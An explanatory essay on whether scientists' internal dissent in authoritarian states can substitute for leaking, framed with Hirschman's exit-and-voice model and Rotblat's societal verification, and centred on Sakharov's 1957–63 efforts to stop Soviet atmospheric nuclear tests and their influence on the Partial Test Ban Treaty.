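# Scientists' dissent inside authoritarian states as an alternative to leaking

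## How does dissent inside the state differ from leaking?

Some scientists in authoritarian states who thought one of their government's programmes was dangerous have objected to their superiors, or in public within limits the government tolerated. Others have passed information abroad. Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, argued against atmospheric nuclear tests with the officials and leaders he worked for. Since 2023, Chinese scientists have signed joint warnings with Western colleagues at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Neither Sakharov's objections nor the joint warnings involved giving secrets to foreigners.

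Whether dissent inside the state can replace a leak depends on the scientist's goal. A scientist may want the government to stop what it is doing, or may want the rest of the world to find out about it, and an act that achieves one can fail completely at the other.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual starting point is *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), in which the economist Albert Hirschman describes how people respond when a firm, organisation or state they belong to gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change things, which he called voice. Voice ranges from a quiet word with a manager to a mass demonstration. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, giving them time and reason to speak up.

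Exit and voice affect each other. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave, because the managers then have something to lose. But where leaving is very easy, the most demanding members, who would have complained loudest, tend to go first. Hirschman (1993) returned to the scheme to examine East Germany, where private emigration and public protest together brought down the communist regime in 1989. In earlier cases, people had mostly turned to one in place of the other.

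Scientists have limited ability to leave or to object when the state controls careers, travel and publication. If the state owns every laboratory in the field, resigning means giving up the profession, and the state can also refuse a passport. In Hirschman's account, the threat to leave gives a complaint much of its force, but under these conditions the threat is mostly empty, except from the few specialists the state cannot replace. Scientists normally publish to put a case to people beyond their immediate superior, and a censor can block publication.

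Penalties can deter dissent even when they are applied irregularly. Krane, in *Opposition Strategy and Survival in Praetorian Brazil, 1964-79*, applied Hirschman's model to Brazil under military rule and argued that uncertainty about the use of repression constrained opposition groups, as did the force itself. A scientist who cannot tell which remark will end a career has reason to avoid many harmless ones. Krane also described political "safety zones" that helped the Brazilian opposition survive. For a scientist, the equivalent might be a closed academy meeting or a senior patron who takes the objection to the leadership and shields the person who made it.

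Many people in this position will say nothing. Brito Vieira (2020), in *The Great Wall of Silence*, argued that Hirschman's model neglects silence and that silence belongs beside exit and voice as a core concept for explaining how long authoritarian regimes last. A foreign observer usually cannot tell whether the staff of a quiet laboratory are content or afraid.

### Four choices for one insider

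Suppose a microbiologist at a closed state institute learns that its vaccine project is a cover for a weapons programme, and thinks the programme could end in catastrophe. All information about the programme is protected, meaning that the state forbids the people who have it to disclose it.

A scientist who writes to a minister to object is engaging in internal dissent, or voice. This means objecting to one's own authorities, or in forums they permit, without disclosing protected information to outsiders. Her letter can contain secrets and still count as internal dissent, as long as the minister has clearance to read them.

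She may also sign a statement by foreign scientists that calls on all governments to renounce such weapons. If her government has approved the signature, or knows about it and lets it pass, her statement is permitted and is not necessarily dissent. The government may agree with every word, or may like the impression the signature makes abroad. If she signs without permission, she has gone outside the forums her authorities allow, but she has still revealed nothing.

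A weapons scientist may publish an essay in a foreign magazine arguing that the type of weapon she works on endangers everyone, without mentioning her institute. The essay is not a leak, because it gives her opinion and reveals no secrets about the programme. Unless the authorities tolerate it, it is not internal dissent either, but open dissent, which falls between the two. Her government may punish it as harshly as a leak.

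Finally, she may hand documents to an international inspectorate. That is leaking, which means giving protected information to people the state has not authorised to have it, at home or abroad. It is also external reporting, which means giving a foreign government, an international body or the foreign press information about what one's state is doing. Showing the documents to a colleague who lacks clearance would be leaking but not external reporting. She could also report externally without leaking, by describing to a foreign journalist something any passer-by can see from the road, though broad secrecy laws leave few such facts unprotected.

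Leaking discloses a state's secrets, while dissent can criticize the state without disclosing them. The two are easy to confuse, especially for people who admire the motive behind them. In *Societal Verification* (1993), the physicist Joseph Rotblat named Sakharov, Mordechai Vanunu and the Rosenbergs in one sentence, as people whom states had punished after they put humanitarian needs above national law. The Soviet Union exiled Sakharov for his public criticism, which gave foreigners no secrets. Israel imprisoned Vanunu, a nuclear technician, for giving a British newspaper details of its weapons work, and the United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg as Soviet spies.

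### Influence and evidence

An act has an influence function, which is its power to change what the state does, and an evidence function, which is its power to let outsiders find out what the state is doing. For the microbiologist's four choices they come apart like this:

| What she does | How it might influence the state | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Writes to a minister | Directly, if the minister listens or a patron takes up the case | Nothing; they never see the letter |
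| Signs a permitted foreign statement | Indirectly, by giving sympathetic officials something to cite | That her government let her sign |
| Publishes an essay abroad with no secrets in it | Indirectly, through opinion at home or abroad, with a risk that officials dig in | Her opinions |
| Hands documents to an inspectorate | Indirectly, through foreign pressure | The programme itself, if the documents are genuine |

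A letter of dissent could persuade a minister to close a programme without anyone abroad ever learning that it existed. Leaked documents could expose the programme but fail to stop it, if the government denies everything, moves the equipment and carries on. Exposure can still influence the government later by bringing sanctions or embarrassment, but this is not certain.

Even when outsiders are convinced that a dissenting scientist is sincere, they still have to ask whether the state has changed course and whether they know what it is doing. A sincere scientist may have no effect on policy, and a colleague who signs a statement on instruction may accidentally help to shift it.

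A little probability makes the evidence function more exact. Let V be the claim that the state is running the secret programme, and let A be the act that outsiders observe. On observing A, outsiders should multiply their odds on V by the ratio

P(A | V) / P(A | not V),

that is, by how much more likely the act is if the programme exists than if it does not. Say they start at 10 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the government would allow its scientists to sign a general statement 30 per cent of the time whether or not it had a programme, the ratio is 1 and the outsiders stay at 10 per cent, however heartfelt the signature. Now say that convincing documents would reach them 2 per cent of the time if the programme existed, and 0.01 per cent of the time if it did not (because somebody forged them, for instance). The ratio is 200, the odds become 200 to 9, and the probability rises to about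 96 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the contrast does not depend on them. A government that decides which statements to permit can make sure that the permitted ones look the same in both cases.

So "substitute" has to mean different things for the two functions. For influence, internal dissent is a substitute for leaking if it changes the state's conduct about as often and as much as a leak would have in the same circumstances. It could easily be more effective, because a minister may listen to a trusted adviser but treat the same person as a traitor after a leak.

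For evidence the test is harder. Outsiders would have to learn from the dissent roughly what they would have learned from the report, early enough to act and in enough detail for inspectors to check. Internal dissent discloses no protected information by definition, so it can offer them hints at best, such as a well-known signatory who suddenly stops signing. One might reply that dissent which stops the programme leaves nothing to report. That is true, but the other parties to a treaty need to know that the programme has stopped, and a successful private letter gives them no way of knowing. (How far a scientist's access to the minister makes leaking more or less likely is a further question.)

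### Societal verification

Insider reports matter to treaties because citizens and employees can help check compliance, alongside inspectors and instruments. Rotblat named this societal verification, though he defined it more widely, to include all non-technical monitoring. He had worked on the Manhattan Project and wanted a treaty that eliminated nuclear weapons, which he thought instruments alone could not protect. For other weapons, he wrote, verification that is 90 to 95 per cent effective is generally acceptable. But if nuclear weapons were eliminated, a state that hid only a few bombs might be able to blackmail everyone else.

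The idea is much older than the name. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023) traces it to a 1946 essay by Leo Szilard, another Manhattan Project physicist. In the late 1950s Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, called it "inspection by the people". Melman reasoned that a major evasion of a disarmament agreement would need many people, and that a leak from any one of them would be enough to frustrate the use of a secret stockpile (Bansak, 2012). In *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958), he estimated that a force able to devastate one of the larger land areas of the earth would need 200 to 400 big missiles, which would take 40,000 to 80,000 man-years of labour to build.

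If each of n people independently reports a violation with probability p, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a thousand people, that chance is more than 99 per cent if p is 0.5 per cent, but under 10 per cent if p is 0.01 per cent. Melman's argument therefore holds only while each person's willingness to report stays above some small threshold. It also assumes that people decide independently, but a frightening arrest makes everyone in the institute more cautious at the same time.

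Much of the early work proposed ways to raise p, and Rotblat's chapter collects several of these proposals. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn wanted a duty to report violations to a United Nations inspection service, with rewards, asylum for informants and their families, and a ban on punishing them. Lewis Bohn, who had set out the idea in a RAND Corporation memorandum, wanted every government that signed an agreement to make it a crime to keep a violation secret from the international agency. Rotblat adopted the central point, that the treaty itself should oblige states to write a right and duty of reporting into national law. Disclosure to the international body would then no longer be a crime. The microbiologist who hands her documents to the inspectorate would still be reporting externally, but she would not be leaking, because her own state would have authorised the inspectorate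 to receive them.

Szilard (1961), in *On Disarmament*, a paper for the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed disarmament, suggested giving citizens who reported illegal weapons a tax-free million dollars and the freedom to take it abroad. He also proposed a game in which the American government would deliberately hide some bombs and rockets for citizens to find and collect rewards. The government would deposit a sealed record of each weapon with the international commission, mixed in with envelopes of blank paper. Other governments could open a random sample of envelopes from time to time to work out how long a hidden bomb usually stays hidden. Since an illegal bomb should be no harder to find than one hidden for the game, this would in effect measure the chance of exposure, at least in a country where people believed the invitation to look.

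He was less sure about the Soviet Union. After raising the subject with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in October 1960, he was convinced that Moscow would seriously consider letting Soviet citizens and scientists report violations to an international commission. He had not settled whether it could create the conditions in which they would actually do so. If Khrushchev told the public that over-zealous agencies might be hiding bombs against his orders, Soviet citizens might be confused, since they would find it hard to believe that any agency disobeyed. Melman, who took the United States as his model country for inspection, had seen part of the same difficulty. He remarked that the Soviet sphere had no autonomous organisations of industrial workers and that its people had long been trained in secrecy.

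Interest in citizen reporting faded in the 1960s as the Cold War intensified and reconnaissance satellites offered another way to monitor states. Rotblat revived the idea in 1992, after the Soviet collapse. As evidence that people would report on their own governments, he cited a 1958 opinion poll in six countries. In each country, at least half of respondents said they would report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons. Scientists and engineers were the most willing, at 84 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for other groups. But they made up only about 1.5 per cent of the samples, respondents risked nothing by answering, and all six countries were democracies, as Rotblat acknowledged.

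Rotblat offered an argument rather than data for dictatorships, using Saddam Hussein's Iraq as the example. If Iraq refused to join the treaty, other states would take the refusal as a declaration of intent and impose sanctions. If it joined, it would have to accept monitoring offices on its soil, which would make reporting easier, and a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. The weak point is the risk to the person reporting. To keep out hoaxes, Rotblat suggested that the authority should disregard anonymous reports and check that the person reporting was acting in good faith. An Iraqi engineer would have had to give his name, then rely on the government he had just accused to obey its own law against punishing him. Campaigners later proposed that the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons include a "Rotblat clause" with protections for people who report, but the negotiating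 states did not agree to it.

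## How did Sakharov campaign against atmospheric nuclear tests?

Between 1957 and 1963 Sakharov tried to stop or limit nuclear tests while designing new bombs for the same test grounds. He had joined the hydrogen bomb project in 1948, aged 27, and two years later moved to KB-11, its secret design centre in the town of Sarov, which the physicists called the Installation. The bomb that the Soviet Union tested in August 1953 used a layered design he had proposed. That autumn he became the youngest full member of the Academy of Sciences. According to *"The Installation" and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing* on sakharov.space, he later used this rank several times to put his opinions directly to the country's leaders.

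Sakharov thought his position was odd. In a 1974 autobiographical essay in The New York Review of Books, he recalled that he had no administrative duties and, because he had never joined the Party, was exempt from its ideological discipline. He could see much of the weapons complex and still view it partly as an outsider.

The project's physicists had objected to official policy before. In 1952 a press campaign against Einstein's "idealism" threatened Soviet physics with the kind of purge that had ruined Soviet genetics. Eleven physicists, including Sakharov as the most junior, wrote to Lavrenty Beria, the head of the atomic project, that relativity and quantum theory were the theoretical basis of atomic technology. No purge followed. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, supported the letter and later backed Sakharov on the question of tests.

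The leadership was less open to advice on nuclear weapons. A test in November 1955 killed a soldier and a small girl. At the banquet that evening, Sakharov proposed a toast that the devices should always explode over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the military director of the tests, replied with an obscene story, which Sakharov took to mean that the people who built the bombs would have no say in their use. From 1957, partly influenced by public statements from the physician Albert Schweitzer and the chemist Linus Pauling, he felt responsible for the fallout from the tests.

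### The articles of 1958

On 31 March 1958 Nikita Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing if the other nuclear powers did the same. According to sakharov.space, at about this time Kurchatov, who knew Sakharov's views, asked him to write two articles on the dangers of testing, one for scientists and one for the general reader.

Khrushchev personally approved the popular article, which was ready in May. It came out that summer in several languages in *Soviet Union Today*, a magazine for foreign readers that Soviet citizens could not get. In the previous section's terms, it was a permitted statement. It helped Khrushchev because an article by a Soviet scientist on the harm done by tests made the American refusal to stop testing look irresponsible.

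The American Institute of Physics gives a different origin in its online exhibit *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, where Kurchatov makes his request in 1957 and wants an attack on the American "clean bomb", a hydrogen bomb that would leave little radioactive debris. Sakharov's scholarly article fits both versions, because it opens with the clean bomb and closes with a call to end all tests. In both, the government wanted material to use against the United States, but the American Institute of Physics says Sakharov took the job more seriously than a propaganda exercise.

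Sakharov condemned all the tests, including the Soviet ones. In Sakharov (1958), *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, which appeared that June in the Soviet journal *Atomic Energy*, he added up the harm from every test so far. He also answered two common defences of testing. The first was that cosmic rays expose people to more radiation than the tests do. Sakharov replied that two world wars had added less than 10 per cent to the century's death rate, and nobody thought this made war normal. The second compared tests with cars, which also kill people in the course of progress. Sakharov wrote that cars raise living standards and their accidents come from carelessness for which somebody is legally responsible, whereas every explosion is certain to cause suffering. He argued that this crime would go unpunished, because nobody could prove that radiation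 had caused a particular death.

The articles attracted almost no attention abroad. The American government was translating *Atomic Energy* into English, but hardly anyone outside the weapons programme had heard of Sakharov.

### How many people does a megaton harm?

Sakharov estimated that each megaton (the energy of a million tons of TNT) exploded in the atmosphere would eventually harm about 10,000 people, two-thirds of them through radioactive carbon.

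Edward Teller, the leading American advocate of hydrogen bombs, had argued that more testing would produce almost pure fusion weapons, with little of the fallout that was alarming the public. In December 1957 a Soviet physicist, O. I. Leipunskii, pointed out that fusion also releases neutrons. Nitrogen in the air captures them and turns into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon with a half-life of more than 5,000 years. Sakharov cited Leipunskii and calculated how this carbon-14 would affect people.

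Sakharov first estimated how many neutrons a bomb releases. Splitting a uranium nucleus releases about 180 million electronvolts (MeV) and leaves about 1.5 spare neutrons, or one for every 120 MeV. He worked through the reactions in a lithium-deuterium fusion bomb and found one spare neutron for every 110 MeV. A "clean" fusion bomb therefore makes about as much carbon-14 as a "dirty" fission bomb of the same energy. A megaton of either kind releases about 2.25 × 10²⁶ neutrons, and he assumed that each makes one atom of carbon-14.

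Next he had to work out how much of this carbon would decay inside people over thousands of years. Following it through air, oceans and living things would have been very hard, but cosmic rays have long been making carbon-14 in the upper atmosphere at a steady rate, and the decay of old atoms balances the supply of new ones. Above each square centimetre of the earth they release about 2.6 neutrons per second, and the earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres. In a gram of natural carbon, 0.25 atoms of carbon-14 decay every second. So each new atom will eventually contribute

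0.25 / (2.6 × 5 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 2 × 10⁻²⁰

decays to every gram of carbon in circulation. Multiplied by the number of neutrons, this gives 4.5 million decays per gram for each megaton, spread over the whole life of the carbon-14.

Sakharov calculated the dose from the energy each decay leaves in the tissue, about 0.05 MeV, and the share of body weight that is carbon, about 18 per cent. He arrived at 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ roentgen per megaton. (His own factors give closer to 6.5 × 10⁻⁴, a small difference compared with the other uncertainties.) This is the total dose to an average body, summed over every generation for as long as the radioactive carbon lasts, so no one person receives all of it.

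Sakharov then assumed that the number of people harmed is proportional to the total dose, with no safe level. This is what "nonthreshold" means in his title. About 2 per cent of births involve a hereditary disease due to mutation, he reasoned, and natural radiation causes about 5 per cent of those mutations, at a dose of about 10 roentgens over a lifetime. This gives

0.02 × 0.05 / 10 = 10⁻⁴

cases of hereditary disease per roentgen. Cancer, premature ageing and the faster mutation of viruses and bacteria came out at a similar size each. Added together, they would have raised the figure to about 6 × 10⁻⁴, but because the evidence was vague he used half of that, 3 × 10⁻⁴.

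Finally he assumed that the world's population over the next few thousand years would average 30 billion. Tests would therefore cause

(3 × 10¹⁰) × (7.5 × 10⁻⁴) × (3 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 6,700

cases per megaton. Sakharov's figure is 6,600, because he rounded the hereditary part down to 2,200 before tripling it.

The figure of 6,600 covers only carbon-14. Bombs also scatter strontium-90, which settles in the bones, and caesium-137, which irradiates people from outside. Sakharov used Leipunskii's data to estimate that these two would add about half as many cases again, in the generation then alive and the one after it, bringing the total to about 10,000. Biographers quote one figure or the other, usually as deaths, and don't always explain the difference. Sakharov himself variously wrote of "cases", "victims" and "losses", and his total included people born with hereditary diseases.

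Sakharov put the yield of all tests so far at 50 megatons, which meant about 500,000 victims, and added that the number might already be approaching a million. *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* (von Hippel, 2022) puts the yield by the end of 1957 at about 95 megatons, which by Sakharov's method means about 950,000 victims.

Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, checked the estimate in 1990 and again in 2022. Atmospheric testing ended in 1980 with a total of about 440 megatons. Scaled up to that total, Sakharov's carbon-14 figure comes to about 3 million people. Using United Nations dose estimates and the American National Academies' cancer risk estimates, von Hippel got between 1.3 and 5.2 million, or roughly 3,000 to 12,000 per megaton.

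| | Sakharov, 1958 | Later estimates in von Hippel |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon-14 atoms per megaton | 2.25 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Future world population | 30 billion | 10 billion |
| Serious health effects per sievert (about 100 roentgens) | 0.03 | 0.05 to 0.20, cancer only |
| People harmed by carbon-14 from all atmospheric tests | about 3 million, scaled up | 1.3 to 5.2 million |

The agreement is partly luck, because Sakharov assumed too large a population and too small a risk per unit of dose, and these errors roughly cancel. In 2022, von Hippel gave Sakharov's risk as 0.06 per sievert, but that is the sum before Sakharov halved it for vagueness, and the 6,600 figure uses the halved value. Sakharov also put more weight on hereditary disease than later evidence supports, since studies of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have found no demonstrable genetic harm. Neither he nor the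 United Nations committee allowed for the burning of fossil fuels, which has been diluting carbon-14 with ordinary carbon.

Sakharov's estimates depend on the assumption that harm is proportional to dose even at tiny doses. This is still the standard assumption, but researchers cannot confirm it statistically for the tests, because the extra cases are far too few to detect among the cancers that people get anyway. By his figures, the first 50 megatons would initially harm about 40 people a year worldwide.

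### Kurchatov's trip to Yalta

The United States and Britain did not stop testing in the spring of 1958, and they offered talks only after they had finished their planned tests. Khrushchev ordered preparations for new Soviet tests. Sakharov thought that such a quick reversal would destroy trust in the Soviet Union on the issue of testing. He also feared that it might delay a treaty by several years, which could mean up to hundreds of megatons exploded in the atmosphere.

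In September he took five proposals to Kurchatov. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies has reproduced the page of his memoirs that lists them:

1. The Soviet Union should not test within a year of Khrushchev's announcement, since the Americans and British had said that a year was all they needed.
2. The designers should rework the devices awaiting tests, so that the military could in principle deploy them without testing.
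3. The ministry should drop its rule that no device could enter service without a test.
4. It should invest heavily in computers and new methods of calculation to take the place of some tests.
5. It should develop experiments that modelled particular functions of a device without a full-scale explosion.

Four of the five concern how to keep making weapons. Sakharov was offering the ministry a way to stop the tests while keeping the bombs. A James Martin Center presentation on stockpile stewardship, the practice of maintaining nuclear weapons without explosive tests, quoted the page as a sign that the essentials of stewardship were clear long ago.

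Sakharov chose Kurchatov because he thought no one else had any chance of influencing Khrushchev, and because Kurchatov was the one official in the ministry who might sympathise. They talked for about an hour on a bench outside Kurchatov's cottage at his institute. Kurchatov broadly agreed. He was ill and his doctors had cut his working hours, but he said that if they allowed it, he would fly to the Crimea, where Khrushchev was on holiday, to present the ideas himself.

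Kurchatov made the trip, and Khrushchev rejected the proposals. Sakharov never learned the details of their conversation, but he heard that Khrushchev was extremely displeased and that Kurchatov did not regain his trust before dying a year and a half later. So the objection harmed Kurchatov, Sakharov's patron, more than Sakharov, who kept his post and his access.

The accounts differ slightly. In 1974 Sakharov wrote that one of his memorandums had prompted Kurchatov's trip to Yalta, while in his memoirs he described only the talk on the bench, though he may have brought the proposals on paper. He also recalled in the memoirs that the new tests took place a couple of months after the trip, but according to sakharov.space, they began on 30 September 1958. If that date is right, Kurchatov was asking Khrushchev to call off tests that were days or weeks away. All three nuclear powers stopped testing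 in November, after finishing the tests they had planned, and the pause lasted until 1961.

### The note of July 1961 and the largest bomb

On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev called the nuclear scientists to the Kremlin and told them that tests would resume. (Sakharov gives the date in the extract from his memoirs in Time's *Sakharov*.) The new tests were to support Khrushchev's policy in Germany, where the Berlin Wall was about to go up. Khrushchev had not asked for the scientists' views, and with Kurchatov dead, Sakharov had no one to speak for him. Sakharov wrote a short note and passed it to Khrushchev during the meeting.

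Sakharov quoted the note differently in 1974 and in his memoirs, but the argument is the same in both. He argued that resuming tests would damage the talks on a test ban and disarmament, and would help the Americans improve their weapons or set off another round of the arms race. Neither version mentions fallout. He put the case in terms of Soviet interests, which may have been a tactical choice, since his figures had received so little notice.

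Khrushchev put the note in his breast pocket and invited everyone to dinner, where he spoke about it for half an hour or more. He began calmly, then grew red in the face and raised his voice. Sakharov was a good scientist, he said, but he was poking his nose where it did not belong. Politics should be left to the specialists, and Soviet policy had to rest on strength, even if nobody could say so aloud. Khrushchev added that he would be a "jellyfish" (a "slob" in the 1974 translation), not the head of the government, if he listened to people like Sakharov. According to the American Institute of Physics, Sakharov was the only person at the meeting who openly objected.

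Sakharov went back to the Installation and directed work on the largest bomb in history. It was designed to yield more than 100 megatons, but he decided to halve that to reduce the harm while preserving the test's scientific value. The bomb exploded over Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic, on 30 October 1961, with a yield of 50 to 58 megatons, depending on the source.

His 1958 article shows how much that decision mattered to him. At its estimate of 6,600 cases per megaton, the carbon-14 from the halved bomb would harm 330,000 to 380,000 people, and the full version would have harmed about twice as many. Sakharov had also shown in the article that fusion does nothing to reduce the carbon-14, which on his estimate did most of the harm. The biography at sakharov.space remarks that the test caused no very large contamination because most of its energy came from fusion, but this is true only of fallout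 such as strontium and caesium.

According to the American Institute of Physics, Sakharov built the big bomb because he put too much trust in Khrushchev, who had exposed Stalin's crimes, released prisoners and talked of peaceful coexistence. Sakharov also still cared whether the bomb would work as a weapon. In *More on Sakharov's World as a Weapons Maker*, from the American Institute of Physics, he recalls worrying that it had no good carrier, since an enemy could easily shoot down bombers. He proposed a giant torpedo that a submarine could fire at a port. The idea shocked Rear Admiral Fomin when Sakharov described it to him.

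In March 1962 Sakharov received his third gold medal as a Hero of Socialist Labour. Khrushchev pinned it on him and embraced him. The decree awarding it was secret, like the previous two.

### The duplicate test of September 1962

In the two years after Khrushchev rebuked him, Sakharov kept working through official channels and pushed harder than before. This suggests that he had not lost faith in them, although von Hippel wrote in his introduction to the 1990 reprint of Sakharov's article that the rebuke had ended that faith.

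By the autumn of 1962 the Soviet Union had two weapons centres, Sakharov's Installation and a newer one known as Chelyabinsk-70, under Yevgeny Zababakhin. The centres had separately designed very similar warheads with the same calculated power, and the ministry planned to test both. Sakharov thought the second test would double the number of victims and teach the designers almost nothing.

Sakharov first went to Yefim Slavsky, the minister in charge of the atomic industry, and argued that cancelling one of the tests would not weaken the country's defence. Slavsky refused. Sakharov then went to Zababakhin and offered to give up the test of his own centre's device, which would have hurt the Installation in its competition with Zababakhin's centre.

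Zababakhin's device exploded on 25 September and produced the expected power, but it was heavier than the Installation's, a serious fault in a warhead. The ministry still scheduled the Installation's test. On the eve of the test, Sakharov telephoned the minister, Slavsky, and threatened to resign. Slavsky replied, "We're not holding you by the throat." Sakharov was a specialist who was hard to replace, but his threat had no effect.

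Sakharov then reached Khrushchev by phone in Ashkhabad, in Soviet Central Asia, and begged him to intervene. The next day he spoke to one of Khrushchev's close advisers, but by then the aircraft had carried the bomb to its target. Somebody had moved the test forward by several hours. Sakharov did not say who in 1974. According to the sakharov.space biography, it was Slavsky, who was irritated and wanted to keep Sakharov from interfering. The bomb went off on 27 September, and the lighter device was a triumph for Sakharov's own centre.

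Sakharov put his face down on his desk and wept. In his memoirs he called it probably the most terrible lesson of his life: "you can't sit on two chairs at once." He had tried to be both a trusted designer, whose access to ministers depended on his building whatever the state ordered, and an opponent of the tests. He had assumed that the first role gave him influence in the second.

Sakharov could explain his defeats in 1958 and 1961 because Khrushchev had been dealing with foreign governments and might have known something he did not. The American Institute of Physics points out that the 1962 dispute was domestic and technical, within Sakharov's own field. Despite his medals, his calculations and his willingness to give up his own side's test, he could not stop a single explosion.

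Perutz was harsher in *Patriotic Work*, his review of the memoirs. He saw two Sakharovs who hardly seem to have communicated with each other, the cold-blooded inventor of hydrogen bombs and the fearless campaigner for human rights. The torpedo is evidence for his view. But the two roles were connected, even if they conflicted. Sakharov's campaigning sometimes changed his weapons work, as when he halved the yield of the largest bomb, and his weapons expertise supplied the figures and the five proposals for his campaign.

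Sakharov stayed at the Installation, although the sentence about two chairs is easy to read as a decision to leave. He concluded from it only that he would devote himself to ending "biologically harmful tests".

### Adamsky's memorandum

Negotiations on a complete test ban, under way since 1958, had stalled over underground explosions. Other countries could detect atmospheric tests, but underground ones were hard to monitor from abroad, and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year on each other's territory. President Eisenhower had suggested starting with a ban on atmospheric tests alone, but Khrushchev had turned him down.

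Viktor Adamsky, a theoretical physicist who worked under Sakharov, revived the idea in a memorandum addressed to Khrushchev. He proposed banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where monitoring was easier, while leaving underground tests legal. He argued that the ban could now succeed if the Soviet Union took the initiative. The proposal suited Sakharov because contained underground explosions do not contaminate the air. A partial ban would therefore deal with both fallout and monitoring, though it would let the arms race continue.

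Sakharov again raised his objection through the ministry. He took the proposal to the minister, who had recently defeated him and was staying at a government sanatorium outside Moscow with the deputy foreign minister.

Sakharov dated this visit to 1962 in his 1974 essay, but the biographers at sakharov.space place Adamsky's proposal in the spring of 1963. The 1962 date is Sakharov's own and the earlier testimony, but he was writing about twelve years later, and it would leave an unexplained gap of many months before the Soviet offer of July 1963. Spring 1963 fits better, and it would put the proposal after the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when both governments had a new reason to want an agreement.

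The accounts also differ on who deserves the credit. In 1974 Sakharov wrote that "one of my friends" had brought the idea to his attention, without naming him. Adamsky was still working at a secret laboratory, and being named in a Western magazine beside a well-known dissident could have hurt him. In 1995 he published his own account, *Dear Mr. Krushchev*, under the spelling Adamskii. It describes how he and his colleagues, deeply worried about fallout, tried to persuade Soviet policy-makers to accept a ban on everything but underground tests.

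Some later accounts make Sakharov the central figure. According to another page of sakharov.space, the breakthrough became possible only after he convinced Khrushchev, and the American Institute of Physics says he convinced the leaders to accept what it calls an American proposal. Sakharov claimed less. In 1974 he wrote that it was "possible" his initiative had helped, and in Partisan Review (1981) he said only that he had helped to promote the treaty. He described a meeting with the minister, and it is not clear how the proposal reached Khrushchev from there. Eisenhower had the idea of a partial ban before Adamsky did. Adamsky argued that Moscow should now propose it, and Sakharov got that argument to people who could act on it.

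On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev publicly proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Kennedy agreed, and the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August. Their reasons also included the Cuban missile crisis and years of public protest against fallout. The powers had been trying for years to conclude a comprehensive ban (National Security Archive 2003), but the treaty left underground tests legal. Sakharov remained a weapons designer, though from that autumn he also worked seriously on pure science. He stayed at the Installation partly because he believed that his presence there might one day be decisive in a crisis.

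## Did Sakharov's campaign change Soviet policy?

The negotiators who met in Moscow in 1963 to conclude the Partial Test Ban Treaty worked from a draft that American and British diplomats had presented on 27 August 1962, which banned tests in the same three environments. This account comes from *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* by James Goodby, who was on the agency's staff at the time and handled the test-ban negotiations. The boldest claim for Sakharov, in a Scotland-Russia Forum chronology (2024), is that the treaty was "devised on the basis of Sakharov's proposals", which is wrong as a claim about the text.

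A narrower and more plausible claim is that Sakharov and Adamsky helped persuade Khrushchev to accept a kind of ban he had been refusing for years. Goodby similarly wrote that the support of influential Soviet scientists made it easier for Khrushchev to endorse the treaty. His footnote cites Herbert York, an American physicist who had run research at the Pentagon. York's *Sakharov and the Nuclear Test Ban* (1981) called Sakharov's role "major, perhaps crucial". But York wrote while the Soviet files were closed, and seven years after Sakharov published his own recollections. Much of this testimony probably goes back to Sakharov, who claimed only that he might have helped.

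### Three refusals and one acceptance

| Date | What Sakharov wanted | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1958 | No Soviet tests for a year | Khrushchev, approached through Kurchatov | Refused |
| July 1961 | No return to testing | Khrushchev | Refused, with a public rebuke |
| October 1961 | Half the yield for the largest bomb | Sakharov himself | Done |
| September 1962 | One test instead of two | The minister, Slavsky, with an appeal to Khrushchev | Refused; the ministry moved the test forward |
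| Spring 1963 (1962 in Sakharov's account) | A Soviet offer of a partial ban | Khrushchev | Khrushchev made the offer on 2 July 1963 |

In each of the refused requests, Sakharov asked the Soviet Union to give up tests without any promise from the Americans in return. In September 1958 the Americans and British were still testing, and in 1961 Khrushchev wanted a show of strength over Berlin. Adamsky's proposal would bind the Americans too, require no foreign inspectors, and let the designers at Sarov keep testing underground. Goodby records that the leaders of the American Atomic Energy Commission, which built the American bombs, also disliked a complete ban and generally supported a limited one. So by 1963 Sakharov was asking for something that weapons-makers in both countries could accept.

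Soviet scientists had done better when they objected to policy on science. In October 1955, 297 of them, including Sakharov, wrote to the Party's Central Committee against Trofim Lysenko, whose false theories had the state's backing and had crippled Soviet genetics. Khrushchev was outraged, but according to sakharov.space he punished nobody and Lysenko began to lose influence, though he remained powerful into the 1960s. The physicists' letter to Beria in 1952 was also about who should judge a scientific theory. Nuclear tests, however, were a matter of strategy, and in 1961 Khrushchev had told Sakharov to stay out of such matters.

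### The offer already on the table

Khrushchev could have known that a partial test ban was possible without Sakharov, because the United States raised the idea in 1959, 1961 and 1962 (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). In September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered to ban atmospheric tests without inspections. The Soviet Union, which had just resumed testing, said it would accept only a complete ban. In August 1962 the Western delegations presented two draft treaties, one for a complete ban and one for a partial ban, and the Soviet delegation immediately rejected both.

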